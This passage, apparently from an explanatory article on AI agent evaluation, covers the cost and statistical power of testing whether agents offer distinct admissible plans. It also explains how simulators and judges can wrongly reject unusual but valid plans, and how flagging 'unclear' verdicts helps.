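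Eight plans need up to 32 individual tests, and four admissible plans need six pairwise comparisons. For 100 tasks, that is up to 3,200 individual tests, which would take a person more than 100 hours at two minutes each. Programs and judges can do much of this work, while people check a random sample and any case where judges disagree.

Testing fewer tasks saves money but makes it harder to tell agents apart. With 40 solvable problems, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues needed a difference of at least 25 percentage points for statistical significance after correcting for the number of comparisons. The clinic example illustrates how the protocol works but can't establish which of two agents is better.

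The full protocol is suitable for comparing agents that many people will use, or for plans that could cause serious harm. It would be excessive for someone who wants three ideas for dinner. A person making a single decision could check the permissions, ask what would make each plan fail, and look for two plans that don't fail for the same reason.

### When it rejects good unusual plans

The tests are most likely to be wrong about plans that the evaluator didn't expect. A simulator that doesn't include the ferry would reject plan C. A judge might reject a plan to phone the hospital's dispatcher and ask for the hospital's van, because it resembles plan H. But asking the dispatcher is allowed, and it might be the best plan.

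An evaluator can reduce these errors by letting judges answer "unclear" and sending those plans to someone who knows the task. The evaluator should report the distinct count both with and without the unclear plans. If the count is three without them and six with them, the evaluator doesn't yet know how much choice the agent has offered. The evaluator should also review some confident rejections, because a judge that has never seen a good plan of a certain kind may confidently reject one.
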